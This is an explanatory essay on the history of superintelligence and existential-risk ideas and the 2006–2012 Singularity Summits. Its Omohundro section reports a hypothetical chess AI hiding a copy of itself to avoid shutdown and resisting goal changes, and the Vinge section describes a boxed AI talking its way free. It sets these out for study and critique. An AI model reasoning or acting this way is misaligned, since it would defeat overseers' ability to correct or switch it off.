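# How early conferences and outreach shaped public discussion of superintelligence and existential risk

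## The ideas and organisations before the first conference in 2006

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Until the mid-2000s, the people who argued about the consequences of building one were mostly science-fiction writers, a few philosophers and computer scientists, and the subscribers to a handful of internet mailing lists. Between 2006 and 2015, a small set of conferences, public talks and expert meetings brought the question to much wider audiences, along with the question of whether humanity might destroy itself, through this technology or another, in the lifetime of people then living. The organisers worked with existing ideas. By the end of 2005, the main arguments were all in print, and people were already divided between those who looked forward to such machines and those who feared them.

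### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, unlike a chess program, which does only one kind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave a reason to think that superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The argument works only if each improvement makes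 the next one easy enough for the series to continue, which might not happen if, for example, the designer became twice as able but the next design was ten times as hard.

Good was both hopeful and wary. His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Alan Turing had been blunter in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints a passage in which he said that once machines could think they would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control".

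Good's paper began as conference talks. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he mentions a meeting on "biocommunications" in Los Angeles in October 1962 and an engineers' meeting the following January. The next important statement was also a talk. In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, addressed a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

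The singularity, as most people loosely use the word, is a supposed point at which technology, usually AI, changes the world so fast that life after it is hard to foresee. Vinge used it for the point at which "our models must be discarded", and noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a singularity decades earlier, though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress speeding up. Vinge considered a mind greater than ours essential to the singularity, and he saw four ways to get one: a single computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up", people might join so closely with their computers that together they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He thought joining people with computers was probably an easier route than pure AI. He had been trying out the idea of the singularity for a decade; in *Miscellaneous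 nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his writings, he calls a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

Vinge's 1993 talk already contained much of the later debate about controlling AI. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining a superhuman machine and using only its answers. Vinge replied that if you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely, over years of your own time, devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour versions without them. He thought competition would also prevent any ban from holding. He considered human extinction one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening.

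Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he suggested, growth in computing power would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge.

### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Vinge's most devoted readers were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. In the 1990s they argued mainly on email lists, the best known of which was Extropians. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also records lists named Singularitarian and transhuman and, from February 2000, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI then about twenty years old, met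 the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the Extropians list.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to bring about the singularity by writing a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005, which he meant as a deadline rather than a forecast. He feared that nanotechnology, the building of devices molecule by molecule, would give somebody the means to sterilise the Earth, and he wanted a superhuman mind in place first to prevent it. He was therefore concerned about human extinction from the start, but he saw AI as a protection against it rather than a cause.

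The plan included a publicity strategy. Yudkowsky hoped to win over rich people in Silicon Valley and programmers, then readers of *Wired* and science fiction, without politicians interfering or television making "fad" programmes about the idea. He doubted that it would stay among enthusiasts for long, because he thought it was too powerful and that someone else would spread it if his side did not.

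In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI's own history gives the original aim as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Within about eight months Yudkowsky had begun to doubt that great intelligence would bring good intentions with it, and he turned from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a "friendly" one. Friendly AI, his term, means a very capable AI whose goals are, and stay, good for people. Keeping the goals good is difficult because a machine that rewrites itself might rewrite its goals as well. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. In a later statement of purpose, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its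 work as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### Joy, Bostrom and the study of extinction

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the first to bring the fear to a large general readership. His position made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) dated his alarm to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Joy had thought intelligent robots were science fiction, but Kurzweil persuaded him that they were a near-term possibility. Joy came to expect that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make such a robot possible.

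Joy's argument rests more on self-replication than on superior intelligence. A bomb goes off once, but robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could all copy themselves. They would also need no rare materials or large plants, so a small group, or even one person, could do what had once required a state. Joy considered building shields against them but judged the shields as dangerous as the weapons. He instead proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to give up certain lines of research, policed by inspection and modelled on the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He conceded that this would be difficult because the technologies were commercial and their makers had strong reasons to continue. The essay drew attention well beyond *Wired*. Karin (2000), who directed a supercomputing partnership in the United States, reported in July that it was "getting a lot of buzz"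 and that Joy had taken his worries to CNN and the Aspen Institute.

Joy had raised an alarm without a theory of the danger. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and transhumanist then at Yale, supplied one in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A world war or a deep global recession harms everyone, but humanity can recover from it. The paper defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically limit what that life could become. Existential risks belong to a larger class, global catastrophic risks, which includes any risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale.

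The distinction matters in practice because people have learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes through trial and error, and an existential disaster would leave no chance to try again. Protection against one is also a benefit that everybody shares, so markets will tend to provide too little of it. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about these risks. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion, and the paper gives no calculation for the figure.

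He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly. Nuclear war came second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in came third, and a "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth. In his example of the AI danger, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This happens without any malice, because the machine's makers gave it a goal that left out everything else they cared about, and the machine had the power to achieve that goal.

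The definition reflects transhumanist values in a way that is easy to miss. It counts any permanent loss of potential as an existential disaster, including a future in which people live on comfortably but never develop beyond their present form. Bostrom even recommended developing superintelligence early because he thought it would help reduce the other risks, a view close to Good's 1965 claim and Yudkowsky's plan. Readers who did not want a "posthuman" future could accept the part about extinction and reject the rest, as many later did.

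The people involved knew one another. Bostrom had first presented the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, and he thanked Bill Joy and Brian Atkins for their help. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which ran until 2024. The FHI gave the study of extinction a base at Oxford University, while the Singularity Institute was never part of a university.

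### Kurzweil's dates

That same year, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made "singularity" a familiar word. Kurzweil used it for a future period of technological change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Vinge had imagined a mind that would far surpass ours, but Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, live as long as they wished and become vastly more intelligent. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology improves exponentially. People expect steady improvement, he argued, and so are always surprised.

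Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges could not tell it from a person, and that the singularity would come in about 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts reconstructed the arithmetic behind the second date. Kurzweil estimated the combined power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would be spending about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new machines would roughly equal all human brains. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains.

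AI Impacts found the choice of a billion hard to justify, since matching the whole of humanity in the 2030s would already seem to be a profound disruption. Kurzweil's calculation also covers only hardware. For the software he relied on brain scanning. He said its resolution and data were doubling about once a year, but he never showed that understanding would keep pace. His dates are best read as an extrapolation that ends in a guess. They were easy to remember, however, and neither Joy nor Bostrom had offered anything so simple. Newspapers also covered the book. Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, a selection meant to flatter, quotes *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times*. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer found in the book "a breathtakingly better world".

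### How AI researchers saw the matter in 2005

Most AI researchers avoided the subject. Some of the field's founders had promised human-level machines within a generation, and funders had twice cut their support when the results fell short, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Researchers called these periods "AI winters". Many now preferred to say that they worked on machine learning, speech recognition or computer vision, where they could measure progress. They had only just repaired their reputation, and grand claims about thinking machines could damage it again. Vinge had already repeated the gibe that enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Even Yudkowsky, in his 1999 plan, called the promise to replace human experts a "minefield".

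Few of them held that such a machine was impossible. Vinge described a 1992 workshop whose participants generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than a brain, but disagreed widely about how much computing power it would take. Doubters probably did not attend, since the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The philosopher John Searle argued that no robot could be conscious, and Douglas Hofstadter, whom Kurzweil quotes, wondered whether our brains might be too weak to understand themselves. But the common attitude was that human-level AI was too far off to plan for, so scientists in the field paid little attention to its dangers and left the subject to outsiders.

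### Two stories

By the end of 2005, there were two frames for superintelligence, or ways of presenting it that made some questions prominent and hid others. Kurzweil presented progress as a curve leading to longer lives and greater intelligence, so the interesting questions were when this would happen and how to prepare. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described a machine that does what its makers specified rather than what they wanted, a mistake that might leave nobody to correct it. In their frame, the machine's goals mattered more than its arrival date. The two sides disagreed about whether a good outcome would come more or less by itself.

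Both sides nevertheless expected machines to overtake people, thought the change too attractive to stop, and had learned much of this from Good and Vinge. Their views also overlapped in other ways. Kurzweil's book has a section on existential risks and another on protection from "unfriendly" AI, and Bostrom wanted superintelligence sooner rather than later. Neither side paid much attention to whose jobs the machines would take or who would own them, though Vinge and Joy had both touched on these questions. The Singularity Institute stood between the two sides. Its name suggested the future Kurzweil predicted, but its staff were increasingly occupied with the dangers Bostrom feared. The conference it launched in 2006, the Singularity Summit, gave a platform to both views.

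## The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012: who spoke and about what

The first Singularity Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, the spring after Kurzweil's book came out. According to michaelroyames (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, a notice on a public events site, the university's Symbolic Systems Program hosted it in a hall with about 1,800 seats. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, an announcement for readers interested in living longer, named the Singularity Institute as the main force behind the event. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the organiser's own history of the series, lists the founders as the institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal.

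The Summit became an annual event, held in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternating between New York (2009 and 2011) and San Francisco (2010 and 2012). It usually had about 25 speakers over two days. By 2007 people had to buy tickets. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, the transcript of his talk that year, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) joked that with government funding nobody would "have to pay fifty bucks to get in".

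Attendance estimates vary. MIRI says the event regularly drew over 800 people. For 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro, 2007) reports about 1,000 people and more than 40 media outlets, while *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report for the magazine *Reason*, gives about 600 people. Omohundro spoke at the event and advised the institute, so Bailey's lower figure may be safer.

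Many attendees worked in technology and finance. Forbes (2009) reported on two hedge fund managers who had flown from London for the weekend because they thought the singularity vital to their long-term investments. It also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had stayed away. He said nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the subject, and that AI comparable to a human was "really hard" and nowhere close.

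Kurzweil was the only person on the programme in all seven years, joining by video link in 2007. Yudkowsky appeared in five of those years. Thiel appeared in four, as did Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI. Michael Vassar, who became the institute's president, appeared in three. Bostrom spoke only at the first Summit. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind.

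### What the talks were about

The table below gives a rough count of the talks in each year, based on the titles listed on the organiser's page. It counts each talk once, under its main subject, and leaves out welcomes, panels, interviews, debates and question sessions. The AI risk category is broad and includes any title about danger from very capable AI, the values or rules such AI should have, an intelligence explosion, how to make the singularity turn out well, or giant risks in general. The classification uses titles alone, except for the 2007 talks by Omohundro and Hughes, whose transcripts deal largely with danger although their titles do not mention it. Talks with unclear titles go under "Other".

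| Year | AI risk | Building AI | Brain and mind | Life extension and medicine | Forecasting and the singularity | Business and economics | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 2007 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 2008 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 2009 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 26 |
| 2010 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
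| 2011 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 23 |
| 2012 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| All years | 17 | 24 | 14 | 11 | 24 | 7 | 29 | 126 |

The organiser's list omits a 2010 debate between Terry Sejnowski and Dennis Bray on whether people would soon emulate biological systems, which a second index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, includes. Titles are also poor evidence of what a speaker said in passing. No title from 2008 mentions danger, but it may well have come up in Vinge's interview or Kurzweil's debate that year.

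Even so, the change is too large for a few doubtful titles to explain. The Singularity Institute's conference broadened from the institute's own subject to science and the future in general. AI risk was the subject of 10 of the 30 talks in the first two years and 7 of the 96 that followed. Forecasting fell from over a third of the talks to about a seventh. No title in the first two years concerned brain science or medicine, but about a quarter of the later ones did. In 2012, Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence, Linda Avey on personal genomics and Stuart Armstrong on how people predict AI, and only one talk, by the institute's director Luke Muehlhauser, had "peril" in its title.

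### Bostrom on extinction, 2006

Bostrom's 2006 talk, "Artificial Intelligence and Existential Risks", was mostly about the risks. For a lay audience, he turned the classification from his 2002 paper, which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly, into a diagram (Bostrom 2007, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*). A stolen car harms one person, who can recover. A thinner ozone layer affects the whole world, but people can endure it. Ageing may kill everyone now alive, but a later generation might cure it. Existential risks are in the far corner of the diagram because no later generation could repair the damage.

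Bostrom then sorted existential disasters by how they would unfold. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people live on but permanently lose the chance to develop into something greater. In a "shriek", they do develop, but only into a narrow and poor version of what was possible. In a "whimper", a flourishing civilisation slowly evolves away from everything it valued. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, and a flawed superintelligence and a single uploaded human mind that improves itself and takes over among the shrieks. He said little else about AI, except that he thought the danger was easiest to see if AI improved very fast, but believed it remained if progress was slower.

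Bostrom wanted his listeners to worry about human-made hazards rather than natural ones. Humanity has survived earthquakes, asteroids and volcanoes for at least 100,000 years. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each of those thousand centuries, the odds of surviving them all would be about 1 in 23,000, so the true risk is probably much lower. Humanity has no comparable record of surviving technologies that do not yet exist.

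He estimated the total risk at 25 per cent and cited two other estimates: 50 per cent over the next hundred years, from the astronomer Martin Rees, and 30 per cent over the next five hundred, from the philosopher John Leslie. He admitted that all these numbers were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent", but still spoke of a consensus among those who had studied the matter. That consensus is weak evidence, because it consisted of only four authors and, as he pointed out, people who think the danger is great are more likely to write about it. He also argued that even a risk of 1 or 2 per cent would deserve attention because so much is at stake. This argument does not rely on the estimates, but it does depend on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist.

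He explained why so few people took an interest by describing an experiment in which researchers asked how much people would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people's concern barely grows when the number of victims rises a hundredfold, it may not grow much when the victim is the whole human species. He told the philanthropists in the audience that even a tiny reduction in existential risk might be worth more than anything else they could fund, at least from a utilitarian point of view. He mostly proposed more research, including on Friendly AI.

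One listener, Dick Lepre, who wrote a blog on macroeconomics, told readers of Daily Kos that he was "stunned" by how many speakers feared that the future Kurzweil described would end in disaster. He attributed their fear to a dislike of technology.

### Yudkowsky's three meanings of "singularity", 2007

By the second Summit, in 2007, people were using the word "singularity" in incompatible ways. The 2006 programme had defined it as an "event horizon" beyond which models of the future fail. Kurzweil used it in his book for a period of very rapid change, and in 2007 the institute defined it as the technological creation of an intelligence greater than human. Yudkowsky tried to sort out these meanings in a talk on the opening day. In the written version, published that month, Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest "core claim" and a bolder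 "strong claim".

The accelerating-change school, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological progress keeps speeding up. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds greater than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as it does.

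Yudkowsky counted himself in Good's intelligence-explosion school, whose core claim is the loop that Good described in 1965. In his strong version of the claim, Yudkowsky compared this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement leads to on average. If the number is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about nine more and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, each original improvement is producing more than a hundred new ones by the fiftieth round. Yudkowsky claimed that the number exceeds one, and that the process would run at the speed of transistors rather than nerve cells until it had created superintelligence.

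All three core claims can be true together, but the strong claims conflict over what happens after machines overtake people. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099 means predicting what superhuman minds will do, which the event-horizon school considers impossible. It also assumes that the curve keeps its shape, while the intelligence-explosion school expects progress to leave the curve as soon as the designers are no longer human. Yudkowsky did not spell it out, but the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also conflict, because anyone who predicts that machines will rapidly improve themselves up to the limits of physics is already predicting a good deal about what happens after they overtake people.

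Yudkowsky disliked hearing the three ideas "mashed up into Singularity paste". He disliked even more a fourth meaning he found among people who had read about the subject second-hand, that a group of crazy nerds believed something huge and unspecified was about to happen. His distinctions helped attendees. Anne Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, used them to explain that she found smooth forecasts mostly absurd and the intelligence explosion worth investigating. But the institute kept the ambiguous name for its conference and kept Kurzweil, the chief advocate of accelerating change, on the programme.

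### Omohundro's chess machine, 2007

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems that was working on self-improving AI. In his talk on the second day of the 2007 Summit, he gave a general reason why a machine with a harmless goal might do harm. Bostrom had told a story about a machine that destroys people to solve a mathematical problem, and Omohundro tried to show that such behaviour would follow from almost any goal.

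He began, as Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, records, with the ideally rational agent of economics. This agent has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score for how much the agent wants it, and a set of beliefs about how likely each outcome is. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

Expected utility of an action = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

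Omohundro argued that self-improvement would push any AI system towards maximising expected utility. He did not claim that the systems of 2007 already did this, and people don't either. Everything a machine does uses space, time, matter or usable energy, and a system has a "vulnerability" if it can lose these resources and get nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles until they run out of petrol. Inconsistent beliefs about probability are another vulnerability, because a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that each look fair to the person but together lose them money whatever happens. A theorem going back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s implies that an agent with no such vulnerabilities must act as if it maximised expected utility.

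Evolution removes only the weaknesses that harm animals in their actual surroundings. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had not removed this weakness. A machine that could inspect and rewrite its own program could look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and would have a reason to repair them.

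From this he derived four "drives" that follow from having a goal and being able to plan, rather than being built in. The machine will try to use its resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources, and find new ways of reaching its goal, which he called creativity. An example with invented numbers illustrates self-preservation. Suppose a chess program's only goal is to win games, and it has no fear of death and no regard for its owner's wishes. It expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner switches it off, and it estimates a 10 per cent chance that the owner will leave it on. Its expected number of wins is 100. Hiding a copy of itself on another computer would raise its chance of survival to 50 per cent and its expected wins to 500, so it hides the copy.

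By the same reasoning, the program would protect its goal. If somebody rewrote it to prefer draughts, it would win few games of chess in the future, which is a bad outcome by its current goal. It would therefore guard its utility function, perhaps by storing copies in safe places. More computers, energy and matter would also help it win more games, which is why, in Omohundro's words, you build a chess machine and "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship". He thought the drive to acquire resources was behind most of the frightening scenarios. He proposed choosing the utility function with great care and including human values in it, with help from people who were not technologists.

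Omohundro put the mathematics in a longer paper, which he posted that October. In November he posted a shorter one, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on AGI. The published abstract defines the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave a ten-minute version in Memphis that March. The argument had gone from a public conference to a research audience within six months.

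The Memphis version, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), contains some qualifications, including three cases in which a machine would willingly change its own goals. The first is a goal that refers to itself, such as wanting the stored utility function to read zero. The second is when storing the function takes so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. The third, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, comes from game theory: a machine might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. He also discussed machines that cheat themselves. A program that wants a large number in its "games won" register can simply raise the number, which would not help a program that wants actual victories.

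The simplest objection is that some goals do not produce the drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. These cases do not refute Omohundro, who had said that "almost" any goal produces the drives, but they show that the outcome depends on the goal people give the AI.

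A more serious objection is that the theorem puts very little constraint on a machine's goals. It shows that an agent without weaknesses acts as if it maximised some utility function, but that function need not concern the state of the world years from now. An ordinary chess program compares positions on a board. Being switched off is not among the outcomes it considers, so it does not resist. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's argument on the reading that he was writing about AI "of the kind we already have". The criticism is fair if he meant existing chess programs, but he was describing systems powerful enough to model the future effects of their actions, including effects on themselves, and to pursue a goal over a long period. Whether the drives appear therefore depends on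 whether people build such systems and how they specify the goals, and no theorem about rational choice can settle either question.

Other speakers at the same Summit expected nearly the opposite of what Omohundro predicted. J. Storrs Hall, who works on nanotechnology, argued that fixed moral rules would be inadequate and that designers should give machines something like a conscience. Bailey added that a very capable AI with access to its own code could later change any rules. Hughes warned that a machine's motives "can drift" and that it might edit its own moral intuitions. Omohundro expected a machine to resist that kind of drift. That would be good if its makers got the goal right, but very bad if they did not, because the machine would also resist their attempts to correct it.

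### The case for government

Hughes's presence in 2007 addressed a complaint about the first Summit. Three days before it opened, Bill Hibbard (2006) protested in an email, *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, that none of the speakers would argue for governments to regulate intelligent machines. He thought Bostrom might, but Bostrom had never done so in print. Yudkowsky had made his contempt for regulation clear, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether. Hibbard considered Hughes the obvious person to argue for a position between those two.

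The next year, Hughes agreed with most people in the hall that AGI was likely and dangerous, but he thought their response resembled that of religious movements that expect the end of the world, and had been inherited from them. In his view, they admitted that the outcome might be apocalyptic but still wanted to proceed at full speed, trusting a few people in a laboratory to make the machine friendly. He contrasted this with nuclear war, where people who fear a catastrophe work on arms control and inspection. For AI, he wanted international monitoring for dangerous software and licences for minds with dangerous abilities. He also expected machines to replace most human workers by the middle of the century, and wanted rich countries to share the proceeds through a general "social wage". Marshall Brain's 2008 talk on robots and unemployment is the only later one whose title concerns the loss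 of jobs to machines.

### The sceptics on the stage

The organisers gave critics prominent places from the start. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke second in 2006, after Kurzweil. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who attended, wrote in *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds into computers. A summary of the talk on a philosophy blog, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, adds that Hofstadter doubted the short timescales, the promise of immortality and the "hockey-stick" curves.

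His doubt about the curves has a simple mathematical basis. A graph of exponential growth seems to run flat for a long time and then shoot upwards, but the position of the bend depends on the vertical scale. The quantity grows by the same proportion every year, and stretching or squeezing the scale moves the bend to a different date. Even if we seem to have just reached the bend, we can't use it to tell when the world will change.

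Though sceptical, Hofstadter worried that mainstream scientists were ignoring the central ideas of the singularity. A blogger who attended thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion (*Is the singularity near?*, 2006). Hofstadter's scepticism was also personal. In an interview quoted in *Hofstadter on AI*, he said that if researchers had come close to human intelligence within a few decades, he would have feared "that our minds and souls were not deep". *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* reports that he gave up much of his scepticism in a June 2023 interview, after years of criticising language models.

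Rodney Brooks, a professor of robotics at MIT and a founder of the company iRobot, gave the keynote in 2007. He expected AGI to arrive and pointed out that he had said "when", not "if". But he objected to picturing its arrival the way film writers do, by taking the world exactly as it is and adding one new thing. *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007), a post on a science-fiction blog that quotes the talk at length, includes his comparison with the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783 and could not have imagined an age of flight. Brooks called the singularity "a period, not an event", and argued that by the time an AGI exists, many people will have implants in their brains and robots in their homes, and there may be no clear line between "us" and "them".

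According to Corwin, Brooks also said in this talk that a powerful AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as a Boeing 747 was to come together in somebody's back yard, and suggested that people might not be intelligent enough to build such an AI. The 747 comparison is a good reply to stories in which a computer network becomes intelligent by accident, which Vinge had taken seriously, but it does not apply to Good or Omohundro, who were writing about machines that people build on purpose. Brooks's argument about a changing world is more relevant to them, since people with better tools might manage an AI that we could not. But he was assuming that the last stage of improvement would be slow, and the argument would not help much if that stage took weeks rather than decades.

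Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. He noted that annual world output had grown at a steady rate of about 1.6 per cent for a century, and that growth in life expectancy had not sped up either. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't reflect how much better products have become. Bailey found this convincing and pointed out that an Apple II computer with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, twice the price of a far more capable iMac thirty years later. Norvig and Kurzweil may both be right, in which case computers can improve exponentially for decades while most of the economy does not. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, made the most confident forecast of the weekend. He said that AIs would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less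 than five, but there was still no AGI by the end of 2017.

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil. In an article on consciousness for a special report on the singularity, published around the same time by IEEE, the engineers' professional body, Horgan argued that neuroscientists did not know how the signals of nerve cells add up to a mind, so faster computers would not bring anyone closer to copying one. This counts against Kurzweil, who relied on brain scans for the software, but not against an AI that doesn't copy the brain. Horgan himself confused the two approaches. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he recalled that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

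Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, spoke at the last of these Summits, in 2012, on "AI and the Barrier of Meaning". The phrase comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever break through that barrier. Mitchell's *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020) later explained the phrase as the belief that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems of the day lacked a humanlike grasp of the concepts their makers tried to teach them. In her talk she emphasised analogy, which lets people apply what they know in one field to another, as Darwin did when he compared evolution to economic competition. She set a test for AI but did not prove that no machine could pass it. The journalist Wendy Grossman, who reported the talk in *Finding the gorilla* (2012), objected that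 a famous analogy can also mislead, and that the one between brain and computer might be entirely wrong.

### An unconvinced listener in New York, 2009

Ari Schulman attended the 2009 Summit and reported on it for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism. He found most of the first day dry. The talks were too short for more than an overview, yet many speakers went into more detail than anyone could absorb. Several seemed to be giving an existing lecture with a few words about the singularity added at the beginning and end. During the breaks, he could think of nothing interesting to ask most of the speakers. In another post for The New Atlantis, he wrote that he skipped the next morning's opening talks because they were so far from the subject. His complaint fits that year's programme, in which 12 of the 26 talks covered brain science or miscellaneous topics and 3 covered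 AI risk.

He did enjoy the conversation with the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, and found the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity lively but "mostly bunk". He thought the philosopher David Chalmers gave the best talk of the day because it went straight to the question of whether a singularity would happen. Razib Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, found little to surprise him in the talk on the intelligence explosion by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, because he had talked to her before and already followed the institute's work.

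Schulman was hardest on Kurzweil, who closed the first day with remarks on the other speakers and was the only one to exceed his time, by twenty minutes. In his New Atlantis post on those remarks, Schulman compared the scene to a king "descending after the play" to give his judgement. He also disputed Kurzweil's claim that engineers who copied the brain would come to understand intelligence by copying it, because he saw no reason why reproducing something at a very low level should reveal how it works at a higher one.

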